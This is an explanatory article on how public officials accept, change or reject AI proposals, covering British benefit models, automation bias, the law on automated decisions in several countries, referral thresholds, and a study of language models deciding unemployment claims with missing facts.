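# AI decision support in public administration: how officials accept, change or reject proposals

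## How AI proposals enter official decisions

AI decision support in public administration is the use of software to suggest what a public body should decide, while a person keeps the legal power to decide. A proposal may be a recommended decision, a score, a ranking, a case summary or a set of options. Many proposals come with key figures, such as a probability, an amount or an expected cost. The recipient is usually a caseworker, an official who decides individual benefit claims, permits or asylum applications. Proposals can also go to a political decision-maker, such as a minister, mayor or councillor, who chooses between policies and is accountable for the choice.

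AI proposals appeal to public offices in large part because of the number of cases they handle. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) delivers pensions and benefits to 23 million people, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Work & Pensions 2025-26* (2026), and no office of that size can study every file at length. It is unclear how much officials still decide when they work from these proposals. An official may be free to refuse every proposal but, for lack of time or information, rarely determine the outcome of a case.

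### One claim, from application to signature

A hypothetical claimant has lost a job and applies for an income-related benefit. The file contains an online form, a tenancy agreement, three payslips and a long message in which the claimant explains that their partner has just moved out.

Software can determine which files a caseworker sees, and in what order, before anyone opens a file. *Urgent Journal Messages*, from the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes such a tool for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. A model uses the text of a claimant's message to predict whether it may indicate a risk of harm, and staff can then answer the flagged messages sooner.

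Selection can also determine whether an official looks at a case at all. New claimants who need money before their first Universal Credit payment can ask for an advance. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. Requests that no fraud control flags go through automatically. Previously, every claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment before getting an advance.

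Once a caseworker has the file, a person or software must establish the facts. Software can extract the rent from the tenancy agreement and the earnings from the payslips, and a language model can condense a long message into a paragraph. Beside this summary, the system may show a score, such as the risk of overpayment, and then a recommendation to award, refuse or ask for more evidence. If the caseworker agrees, software can draft the letter explaining the reasons to the claimant. The caseworker signs the letter, and the claimant can challenge the decision.

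Each stage uses the output of the one before, so an early error can carry through to the final letter. Suppose the extraction software reads a one-off back payment on the last payslip as ordinary monthly wages. The summary will then mention high earnings, the recommendation will be a refusal, and the draft letter will cite the earnings as the reason. A caseworker who compares the letter with the summary will find that they agree, because both rest on the same misreading, and can find the error only by checking the payslip.

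### Rules, scores and language models

The term "AI" covers several kinds of software used in official decisions. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort these systems into five classes. They separate learned models that experts can inspect from those that experts cannot, and put agents, which carry out many steps without waiting for instructions, in a class of their own. A coarser division into fixed rules, statistical scores and language models is mostly enough for following a single decision.

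In fixed-rule systems, people write the decision logic in code, such as a rule that refuses applicants whose savings exceed a limit. Florida's ACCESS platform, which determines eligibility for public benefits, works this way. These systems typically fail when someone mistranslates the policy into code and the software applies the mistake to everyone the rule covers. A rule can also do harm when it works as written. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a rule that declines benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which could exclude women on maternity leave.

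Developers build a statistical score by giving a program past cases and their outcomes. The program, rather than a person, finds the combination of features that best predicts the outcome. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses such a score, from 1 to 20, to rate families' risk of child abuse or neglect. Its tool uses logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, so auditors can read the weights. The UK Department for Work and Pensions withholds the equivalent details of its Advances model.

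A score is unreliable when past records don't represent current cases well. Some groups may barely appear in the records, or the recorded outcomes may reflect which cases officials used to check. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is a fairness assessment that tested the department's model for uneven results. For each group, the department calculated the share of requests that the model flagged as high risk and the share of those flags that a caseworker confirmed by refusing payment. It then divided each rate by the rate for a comparison group, so that 1 means parity, and treated any ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 as notable.

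The model flagged claimants under 35 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and caseworkers confirmed a larger share of those flags, which the department took as a sign that the model was finding real fraud. The model also flagged some other age groups more often, but caseworkers confirmed a smaller share of their flags. It flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, though caseworkers refused the flagged requests at an equivalent rate, so a larger proportion of non-UK nationals had a valid request delayed by a check. The median delay was one day for all claimants whose flagged requests were approved. The department judged the risk of unfair treatment minimal, kept the model running and said it would retrain it.

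The Independent Monitoring Authority (2026), a citizens' rights watchdog, examined classified information about the model and was assured that nationality is not a risk factor in it. The gap between nationalities presumably comes from other features of a claim that correlate with nationality.

Language models produce text that can leave out facts or invent them. New York City's MyCity chatbot, meant to guide business owners through local rules, wrongly advised that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute this error to deploying a general model without enough testing on the local task. Omissions may be harder for caseworkers to catch. A caseworker can look up an invented fact in a case summary, but a summary that leaves out a partner's departure reads as smoothly as a complete one.

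These tools have spread quickly in British local government. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, cite a sector survey in which 95% of councils were using or exploring generative AI, and mention automated minute-taking and Microsoft Copilot among the everyday uses. Several of the 17 practitioners and policymakers they interviewed in 2025 described council staff secretly putting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT. One said council traffic to ChatGPT had increased by over a thousand users a month. Interviews like these don't measure how common the practice is, but where it happens, a proposal can shape a decision without being recorded in the file.

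### Who looks, and when

Agencies can use the same software in quite different ways. Under full automation, its output takes effect without anyone reading it. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe Dutch speeding fines as an example. A camera photographs the licence plate, computers use the data to issue and post a fine, and an official considers the case only if the driver appeals.

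In decision support, an official accepts, changes or rejects each proposal before any decision takes effect, whereas in later review, staff check a sample of decisions that have already taken effect. A random sample lets the office estimate its overall error rate. A targeted sample finds more errors per file but gives a skewed picture of the rest. Software is starting to choose the files for review too. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model to pick claims for review. The department said that staff would make all the decisions.

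One service can mix these arrangements. DWP says the model does no automated decision-making on advances, which is accurate for flagged requests because an employee decides them. But an unflagged request can go through with no employee involved, so the model helps determine who gets human attention. Separate legal tests determine whether a given outcome counts as a person's decision.

### The caseworker's room for judgement

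Discretion is the freedom the law leaves an official to choose between lawful outcomes. Scholars use the word in several ways (Hupe, 2013, *Dimensions of Discretion*), and it is easy to confuse discretion with latitude, the freedom officials have in practice. An officer who must decide whether a student's parents count as "unwilling to pay" has discretion if the law leaves that judgement open, but it is only latitude if the officer can ignore a clear rule because nobody checks.

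Discretion matters more in exceptional cases than in routine ones. A case is routine when the relevant facts are on file and settled rules or well-tested patterns apply to them. It is exceptional when a decisive fact, or a conflict between values, falls outside the system's data or rules. Under the old Dutch procedure for traffic fines, the public prosecutor might reduce the fine if a driver could show that a traffic sign had been missing. The new law fixed the amount regardless of circumstances, so the computer handled these exceptional cases as routine.

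An override occurs when an official changes or rejects an AI proposal. It does not necessarily improve the decision, because the proposal may have been correct.

Automation bias means following a system's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, the user never consults evidence they could easily have checked, as when a caseworker signs a proposed refusal without opening the payslips. In the strong form, the user knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway, as when a caseworker has seen a back payment on the payslips that counts against the refusal but still signs. Putting the payslips on the screen may help the first caseworker but will do little for the second.

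Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches one's existing beliefs, including stereotypes. For example, a caseworker might accept a fraud warning about a foreign claimant but question an identical warning about a local one. Because this caseworker overrides some proposals, they may look independent in the statistics. Researchers can use experiments and office records to estimate how often officials behave this way.

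### What sets public decisions apart

A public body needs legal authority for what it does, whereas a shop that uses software to rank its customers is mostly free to do as it likes. In the continental tradition that Bovens and Zouridis describe, the law must also supply a standard for the content of the decision. An AI proposal can therefore be an accurate prediction but not a valid basis for a refusal. For example, a claimant is not ineligible just because people with similar files often turn out to be.

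Public bodies in most democracies also have to give reasons for consequential decisions, so that the people affected can contest them. Language models complicate this duty because they write fluent explanations on request, which, as Rystrøm and colleagues note, need not reflect the basis of the output. A drafted letter may therefore give reasons that played no part in the recommendation.

Equal treatment favours consistency, which is a real strength of software, but it can also require noticing that two files that look alike differ in some way that matters. The people concerned also usually cannot go elsewhere. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, observed that citizens must, with rare exceptions, accept the schools, courts and police of the place where they live, and that poor citizens must accept its welfare arrangements as well. A benefit claimant whom a model treats badly can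 only object or appeal, whereas a bank customer in the same position can try another bank.

### From the counter to the design office

Lipsky's book gave the standard account of these officials, known as street-level bureaucrats. They are public workers, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits or sanctions. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature intended. Since long before AI, heavy caseloads have pushed them to take shortcuts by sorting people into types and processing them in bulk, sometimes fairly and sometimes by stereotype.

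Bovens and Zouridis describe how computers changed decisions on Dutch student grants, one of their two cases. Officials originally had enormous leeway. They might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could afford to pay for the course. Computers were introduced in the 1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, which reduced the officials' leeway. By the early 1980s they could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. They were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice "they merely pressed a button". A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and a person considered an application only if the student objected.

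Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion had moved to the designers, legal staff and IT experts who chose how to define vague terms and turn the statute into decision trees. When they coded the rules on students' travel expenses, they settled on one reading of the law, and the administrative court later rejected it. A designer's misreading affects every student to whom the rule applies, not just the files on one caseworker's desk, and no official at a counter is in a position to notice it.

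The change to expert systems has considerable advantages. Whether an applicant arrived by car, which an official might notice from the window, does not influence an expert system. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported them fully. Most errors in that research arose where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that partial automation might be worse than both full automation and the older practice of officials handling cases at the counter.

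They confined their argument to large offices that decide thousands of cases under if-then rules, and left open whether it would also apply to teaching, nursing or policing. *Digital Discretion*, a later review, concluded that street-level discretion was shrinking, but that the effect depended on policymakers' choices and on how professionalised the workers were. Language models may extend the argument because they can work on case notes, meeting records and other free text that if-then rules could not handle. They also move design choices out of government. With a score like DWP's, the department can decide which past outcomes count as fraud and where "high risk" begins, whereas with a bought-in language model an outside company has already made many of the equivalent choices. One participant in Lyu and colleagues' interviews described councils as more or less at the mercy of their vendors.

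Officials can therefore keep the formal power to decide while losing actual influence, as the grants officers did. The central question about AI proposals is when this happens and what prevents it. DWP has tried one way of preventing it with its Advances model. Employees do not see the risk score, do not learn that the model made the referral, and receive requests from a randomised control group mixed in with the high-risk ones. This means they cannot defer to the score, although they have no say over which requests reach them. Officials can see most AI proposals, and in those cases a signature alone reveals little about how carefully they checked the proposal. An official who accepts 98 proposals in 100 may have read every file and found two errors, or may have read only the two files where they rejected the proposal.

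## When the law treats a decision as made by an official

An official's signature does not settle, in law, who made a decision. A public body has to work that out for each process it runs, because the answer affects what it must tell people, how they can object and whether the decision would survive in court. The legal questions come roughly in this order:

1. Does the statute let a computer make this decision at all?
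2. Is there a decision about a person, with legal or similarly serious effects?
3. Does an official take a meaningful part before the decision takes effect?
4. If no official does, what conditions and safeguards apply?
5. If an official does, did the public body know enough about the system to rely on it?

The law governing the particular benefit, permit or tax usually determines whether software may make a decision. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make social security decisions on the Secretary of State's behalf, as long as an officer is responsible for operating it. Where a statute mentions only a minister, an officer or a council, an office has a weaker legal basis for letting software decide alone. Other legal questions about these decisions mostly fall under data protection law and the principles judges use to review official decisions.

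### The British test since February 2026

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* changed Britain's rules on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR (the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation) with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22 prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, with a few exceptions, whereas the new articles mostly allow them if the organisation provides safeguards. While the bill was before Parliament, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that it removed an existing right for every decision that did not use especially sensitive data.

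Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as a fraud score does. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone.

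Under Article 22C, an organisation that makes a significant decision solely by automated means must tell the person about it and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Article 22B is stricter about decisions based even partly on special category data, such as data about health or ethnicity. The organisation can fully automate these only with the person's explicit consent, or where there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. An office that decides disability benefits therefore has less freedom to automate than one that issues parking permits.

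Parliament left "meaningful" undefined, though Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which arrangements qualify. The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An analyst who could have objected but never looked at the file would satisfy that test, whereas a benefits office cannot rely on an unused opportunity to object.

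### What the regulator counts as meaningful

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's data protection regulator, published its reading of the new articles in March 2026. In the ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, there are five criteria. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
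- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand how the system works, what its outputs mean and where it can go wrong;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO does not present this list as complete, and it expects reviewers to meet the criteria for every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are therefore not enough, because if staff check one file in twenty, the other nineteen people have had a solely automated decision. The review must also come before the decision takes effect, so an appeal afterwards does not mean that a person made the original decision. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

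Designing the system does not count as human involvement in a decision either, because the designers finish their work long before anyone applies. Under the ICO's approach, the judgement of the people who designed the Dutch student grants system would not make any individual grant decision a human one.

In the draft's example of adequate involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This is an easy case because the manager can understand everything the system used. It is harder to know what would satisfy the ICO when a caseworker receives a fraud score built from many features, and the ICO warns that profiling can be difficult for reviewers to explain or challenge.

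The ICO does not treat a system as making a decision when it merely applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. Read literally, this could exclude software that refuses a benefit to anyone with savings above a legal limit. But the ICO lists refusing a benefit among decisions with legal effects, and its benefit-system example of automated decision-making relies on profiling. The draft does not clearly settle whether refusing a benefit based only on a fixed rule counts as an automated decision. An office would be prudent to provide the safeguards anyway.

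The final guidance was still outstanding in mid-November 2026. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May, and the Information Commission took over its functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the new regulator's report on online advertising, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Public bodies have therefore had to apply the new articles with only draft guidance on how to interpret them.

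### When a score is already the decision

The EU has kept the older approach. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, explains that Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises them. Public bodies will usually need legal authorisation, because a benefit award is not a contract and a claimant who needs the money can hardly refuse consent freely. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review".

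The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a debt. A person refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at their score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the Court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, SCHUFA would otherwise have had no duty to explain the score's logic to applicants, and the lender would not have known that logic. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the Court also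 confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they do not invoke it.

The ruling applies most directly when a public body uses a score from another organisation. If a city buys fraud scores from a company and its caseworkers refuse nearly everyone with a high one, the company may be making automated decisions, even though a city employee signs every letter. It is less clear whether the ruling applies when the same office produces the score and signs the decision, because the Court was closing a gap that arises when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. But it would be odd if an office could avoid Article 22 by producing the score itself.

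The ICO's criteria and the SCHUFA ruling can lead to different conclusions about the same decision, because the criteria concern what the reviewer does with a file, while the ruling depended on how closely outcomes followed the score. A caseworker who studies every file and agrees with 98% of proposals would satisfy the ICO, but would follow the proposals about as closely as the lenders in SCHUFA followed the scores. British courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

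Breaches of Article 22 can lead to large fines. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, partly for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or poor reviews, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed.

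### Knowing enough to rely on the system

If an official takes a meaningful part in the decision, the safeguards in Article 22C no longer apply, even where AI strongly influenced the result. British public law still applies, and Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that it requires a public body to find out whether its reliance on the system is justified.

The argument builds on a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils in a hurry while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the previous plan to abolish selection. The House of Lords found the order unlawful. Lord Diplock considered whether the Secretary of State had asked the right legal question and had taken reasonable steps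 to get the information needed to answer it. The Secretary of State knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

This duty to inquire is fairly easy to meet. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court explained that the public body decides what to investigate and how thoroughly. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. But the Court of Appeal held in *Balajigari*, a 2019 immigration case, that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that it has the relevant information.

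Huq applies the duty to inquire to the software as well as to the facts of the case. If an authority relies substantially on a system's recommendation, information about the system's suitability and reliability may be central to a rational decision. The extent of the inquiry would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system. This seems a natural extension of *Tameside*, because an office that acts on an untested assumption about its model is in much the same position as a minister who acts on an untested assumption about teachers. However, this is an argument about how the existing cases should apply, not a ruling.

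Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the usual standard is strict enough. Craig wants a more demanding duty where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that judges can require fuller inquiries without lowering the threshold for intervention, because what a rational authority needs to know already depends on the circumstances.

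The disagreement would matter most for an authority that has done some testing, but not much. Suppose a council has checked a model's overall accuracy but never its accuracy for people with irregular earnings. A judge applying the ordinary standard might accept that a reasonable council could test no further, whereas under closer review the council would have to justify the omission. Huq's version is easier for a court to adopt, but it requires the claimant to prove more, and the council holds the evidence.

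On either view, the duty falls on the authority, so a caseworker does not have to test the model personally, but someone in the office must know how well it works on the cases at hand. *Tameside* concerned a minister, so the duty can also apply to policy choices and the briefings behind them, whereas the data protection rules in Articles 22A to 22D cover only decisions about individuals. Several legal regimes can apply to one tool, so Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) covers public law, data protection and equality duties together.

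### The AI Act's duties from December 2027

The EU's AI Act attaches duties to high-risk systems, whether or not the decision is solely automated. Its Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, as well as some used in asylum and migration. A system that only advises a caseworker can therefore qualify. The Act exempts tools that do not materially influence decisions, for instance because they perform a narrow preparatory task, so a plain document sorter might be exempt. The exemption is not available for systems that profile people, so it would not cover a fraud score.

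Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It also mentions automation bias, but requires only that the system help overseers stay aware of that risk.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to inform individuals when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must cover how human oversight will work.

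These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already in use can have longer. The original Act gave those intended for public authorities until August 2030.

The amendments also softened a general duty on training. Under the text on EUR-Lex, organisations must support their staff in developing AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 will still require competent overseers for high-risk systems.

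### Germany, Canada and the United States

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, meaning room to judge whether an open-ended legal term fits the facts. Section 24 protects exceptional cases by requiring an authority that uses automation to consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automated process would miss. Separate codes govern tax and social benefits. The social code is more permissive and allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

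Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. A department completes a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The directive defines an automated decision system as technology that assists or replaces human judgement, so departments must give notice and explanations even when the system only supports a decision that an official signs.

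In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. As in Canada, an official's involvement does not by itself exempt a system. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

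### 120 proposals in a day

Suppose a well-trained caseworker, who has access to every file and may reject any proposal, signs 120 benefit proposals in a working day of seven and a half hours. That leaves 3 minutes and 45 seconds for each, without breaks.

None of the rules sets a minimum review time, and a caseworker who signs 120 decisions may still have reviewed each one properly. If 100 of the files are simple enough to check in two minutes, the caseworker has 250 minutes left for the other 20, or 12.5 minutes each. But if every file contains payslips, a tenancy agreement and a long message, and a proper check takes ten minutes, the caseworker can check at most 45, so at least 75 people receive a decision that nobody has properly reviewed.

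Under the ICO's criteria, those 75 decisions were solely automated. The caseworker had the authority to change them but did not take account of the relevant data. The office therefore owed each claimant the Article 22C safeguards, and any decision that used health data also had to meet the conditions in Article 22B. In the EU, the office would need a law authorising automated decisions.

In Germany, Section 35a restricts only full automation, so a caseworker's signature may be enough to avoid the restriction. But if the law gives the caseworker discretion, signing without weighing the options is a separate legal error, because the caseworker has failed to use that discretion.

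### How token review escapes the safeguards

In principle, token review does not exempt an office from the British safeguards, but an office can still avoid them because it classifies its own process. If managers record the 120 decisions as human ones, the claimants receive an ordinary letter that does not mention automation. They would need information about the process to challenge that classification, but they are entitled to it only if the decisions are classified as automated. A benefit claimant can still appeal against the result, but the appeal may correct one award without anyone discovering how the office produced the other 119.

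The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". The ICO infers that many of these systems retain some human involvement, but its own work on recruitment gives reason to doubt this. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, summarises a report for which the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers. Many called their tools decision support, but the ICO found that there was often no meaningful human involvement. The employers took part voluntarily and government offices work under different duties, so the findings cannot be used to estimate how common this is in government. They do show that an organisation's description of its process is poor evidence of what its staff do.

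LOTI's *Humans in the Loop* describes a trend among councils of designating an officer as the "human-in-the-loop" for an AI system. The title alone does not ensure meaningful review, because the officer may have full authority over the outcome but no time to read the files.

A second problem would remain even if every office classified its decisions honestly, because Article 22C stops applying once a review is meaningful, however strongly the proposal influenced the official. Yet *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) identifies partial automation, where an official works alongside the system, as the setting where automation bias is most relevant. A claimant whose caseworker read the file but still deferred to a mistaken score has no right under Article 22C to learn that there was a score. Canada avoids much of this problem by requiring notice whenever a system assists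 with a decision. A British office could voluntarily do the same and offer the safeguards to all 120 claimants, though it would then have more objections to handle.

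## Separating routine cases from exceptional ones

A caseworker who receives 120 proposals in a day can properly review the 20 difficult ones only after identifying them. Offices therefore sort cases into two groups. For quick confirmation, an official checks the main facts and signs. For full individual judgement, an official reads the whole file, asks for missing evidence and uses whatever discretion the law allows. An exceptional case sent to quick confirmation will usually get a routine outcome, so the sorting rule can matter as much as the proposal.

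### Reasons to refer a case

The clearest reason to refer a case is legal discretion. If a statute lets an official waive a repayment that would cause hardship, an official who quickly confirms a proposal skips the judgement the statute requires. Section 35a of Germany's procedure act rules out full automation of such decisions for a similar reason. But discretion may affect only part of a case. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch city where a rule engine called Avola applies the written law on welfare eligibility and caseworkers have discretion over the final decision. An office like this could confirm the engine's arithmetic quickly and use the time saved for the questions the law leaves open.

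It also matters how much harm a mistake would do and whether it could be undone. A late parking permit is a nuisance, but a family that wrongly loses housing support may be evicted before its appeal succeeds, and winning the appeal won't get the home back.

The file may also be incomplete. Software can easily detect an empty field or a missing payslip, but it is much worse at detecting that nobody asked the claimant a question the case depends on.

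Many systems also report a confidence figure, such as 97%, with each proposal. The figure is useful for sorting cases if it is calibrated, meaning that about 97% of the proposals marked 97% turn out to be correct. The office can then choose a threshold and refer every case below it.

Finally, claimants can ask for a full review. They often know facts that aren't in the file, and recording a request takes the office little work. But many claimants don't know which facts are legally relevant, and those with an adviser are probably more likely to ask. An office that relied only on requests would miss some of the people who most need a review.

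### Ten thousand claims and one threshold

Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims and its system marks 8,000 as routine. The system's proposals are wrong for 80 (1%) of the routine claims and 300 (15%) of the other 2,000, which the office refers for full review. Each review takes 20 minutes, so the referred claims take about 667 hours. If the office spread those hours evenly over all 10,000 claims, each would get 4 minutes.

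Sorting gives 300 of the 380 wrong proposals a serious review and the other 80 almost none. Whether this is better than spending 4 minutes on every claim depends on how many errors each kind of review catches. If a 20-minute review catches 60% of the wrong proposals it covers, the office corrects 180. A 4-minute review of every claim would have to catch 47% of all errors to do as well, which seems unlikely if the official has to compare payslips with a tenancy agreement. The 60% is an assumption, and experiments on reviewers give a better estimate.

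The threshold determines how many claims the office refers. Suppose the 1,000 least certain referred claims have an error rate of 20%, the next 1,000 have a rate of 10%, and the 1,000 after that, which the office currently treats as routine, have a rate of 4%.

| Claims referred | Wrong proposals among them | Wrong proposals in the quick stream | Hours at 20 minutes each | Minutes each if the office has only 667 hours |
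|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 333 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 80 | 667 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 340 | 40 | 1,000 | 13 |

Going from 1,000 referrals to 2,000 adds 333 hours of work and brings 100 more wrong proposals to full review, or one every 3.3 hours. The next 333 hours bring in only 40, or one every 8.3 hours. If the office refers more cases without hiring anyone, each review gets shorter, and reviewers may start missing errors they used to catch.

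The right threshold also depends on the harm that an error does. Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is wrong, *c* the share of wrong proposals that a full review corrects, *L* the loss from an uncorrected error and *R* the cost of a review. Ignoring the risk that a reviewer spoils a correct proposal, a review is worthwhile when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *R*.

If a review costs £12 and corrects 60% of errors, and an uncorrected error causes a loss of £1,000, referring a case is justified when its chance of error is above 2%. For a loss of £100, the threshold rises to 20%. For a loss of £3,000, it falls to about 0.7%, and a full review would on average be worth its cost even in the routine group, where the average error rate is 1%. Nobody can price an eviction precisely, but an office that uses the same threshold for parking permits and housing support is implicitly treating their losses as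 equal.

Confirming the 8,000 routine claims at one minute each adds 133 hours, and an official who only signs in that minute hasn't meaningfully reviewed the claim.

### The professor with a broken leg

A model's confidence scores cannot separate cases that differ only in facts missing from the data. Suppose 1,000 claimants have identical entries for household, rent and earnings, and the same proposed award is correct for 990 of them. For the other ten, an unrecorded fact changes what they are owed. A perfectly calibrated model would give all 1,000 proposals a confidence of 99%, so no threshold could pick out the ten. A better model trained on the same fields would have the same problem.

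In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a fact that justifies overriding a formula. A formula predicts with 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. It would be unreasonable to stick with the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs.

However, Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed studies in which simple formulas mostly did as well as trained clinicians or better. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their mistaken corrections outnumber the good ones. Suppose a formula is right in 90 cases out of 100. An expert who corrects three of its errors but also changes eight correct predictions ends up with 85.

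This is a serious objection to letting caseworkers dismiss a fraud score because a claimant seems honest. It is weaker when the law makes an unusual fact decisive. If a statute excuses claimants who missed a deadline because they were in hospital, a caseworker who learns of a hospital stay can apply the statute without predicting anything. A sensible compromise is to refer a case as exceptional when someone can name a specific, checkable fact that the proposal left out and explain why it would change the result.

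### Recognising that a fact is missing

Language models can read the free text where such facts often appear, so they might do better than a score built from fixed fields. They would still have to notice when a decisive fact is missing. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this on unemployment benefits in *Learning When Not to Decide*. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment gave them access to the training materials for its own adjudicators.

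For one paper, researchers wrote 250 questions about Colorado law. In 56% of them, they withheld one to four facts that an adjudicator would need, so the correct answer was that the case could not yet be decided. In one case, a worker quits after the employer cuts hourly pay from $35 to $25. The worker's eligibility depends on whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected to it. To judge the first point, an adjudicator should consider, among other things, whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's.

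The researchers gave four systems the same statutes, regulations and official guidance and asked for a clear determination in each case. The systems were right on 84% to 90% of complete cases. On incomplete cases they averaged 15%, because they usually issued a determination anyway. GPT 5.2 did best at 30%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's NotebookLM scored 8%. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. A single missing fact was especially hard to detect. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM identified only 7% of those cases as incomplete, whereas GPT 5.2 identified 70% of the cases with four facts missing.

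The original prompt asked for a determination and did not mention that the models could withhold one, so part of this failure may come from the instructions. When the researchers told the models to answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing, GPT 5.2's score rose from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones. An office using the model with these instructions would make fewer premature decisions but would keep some claimants waiting for evidence it did not need.

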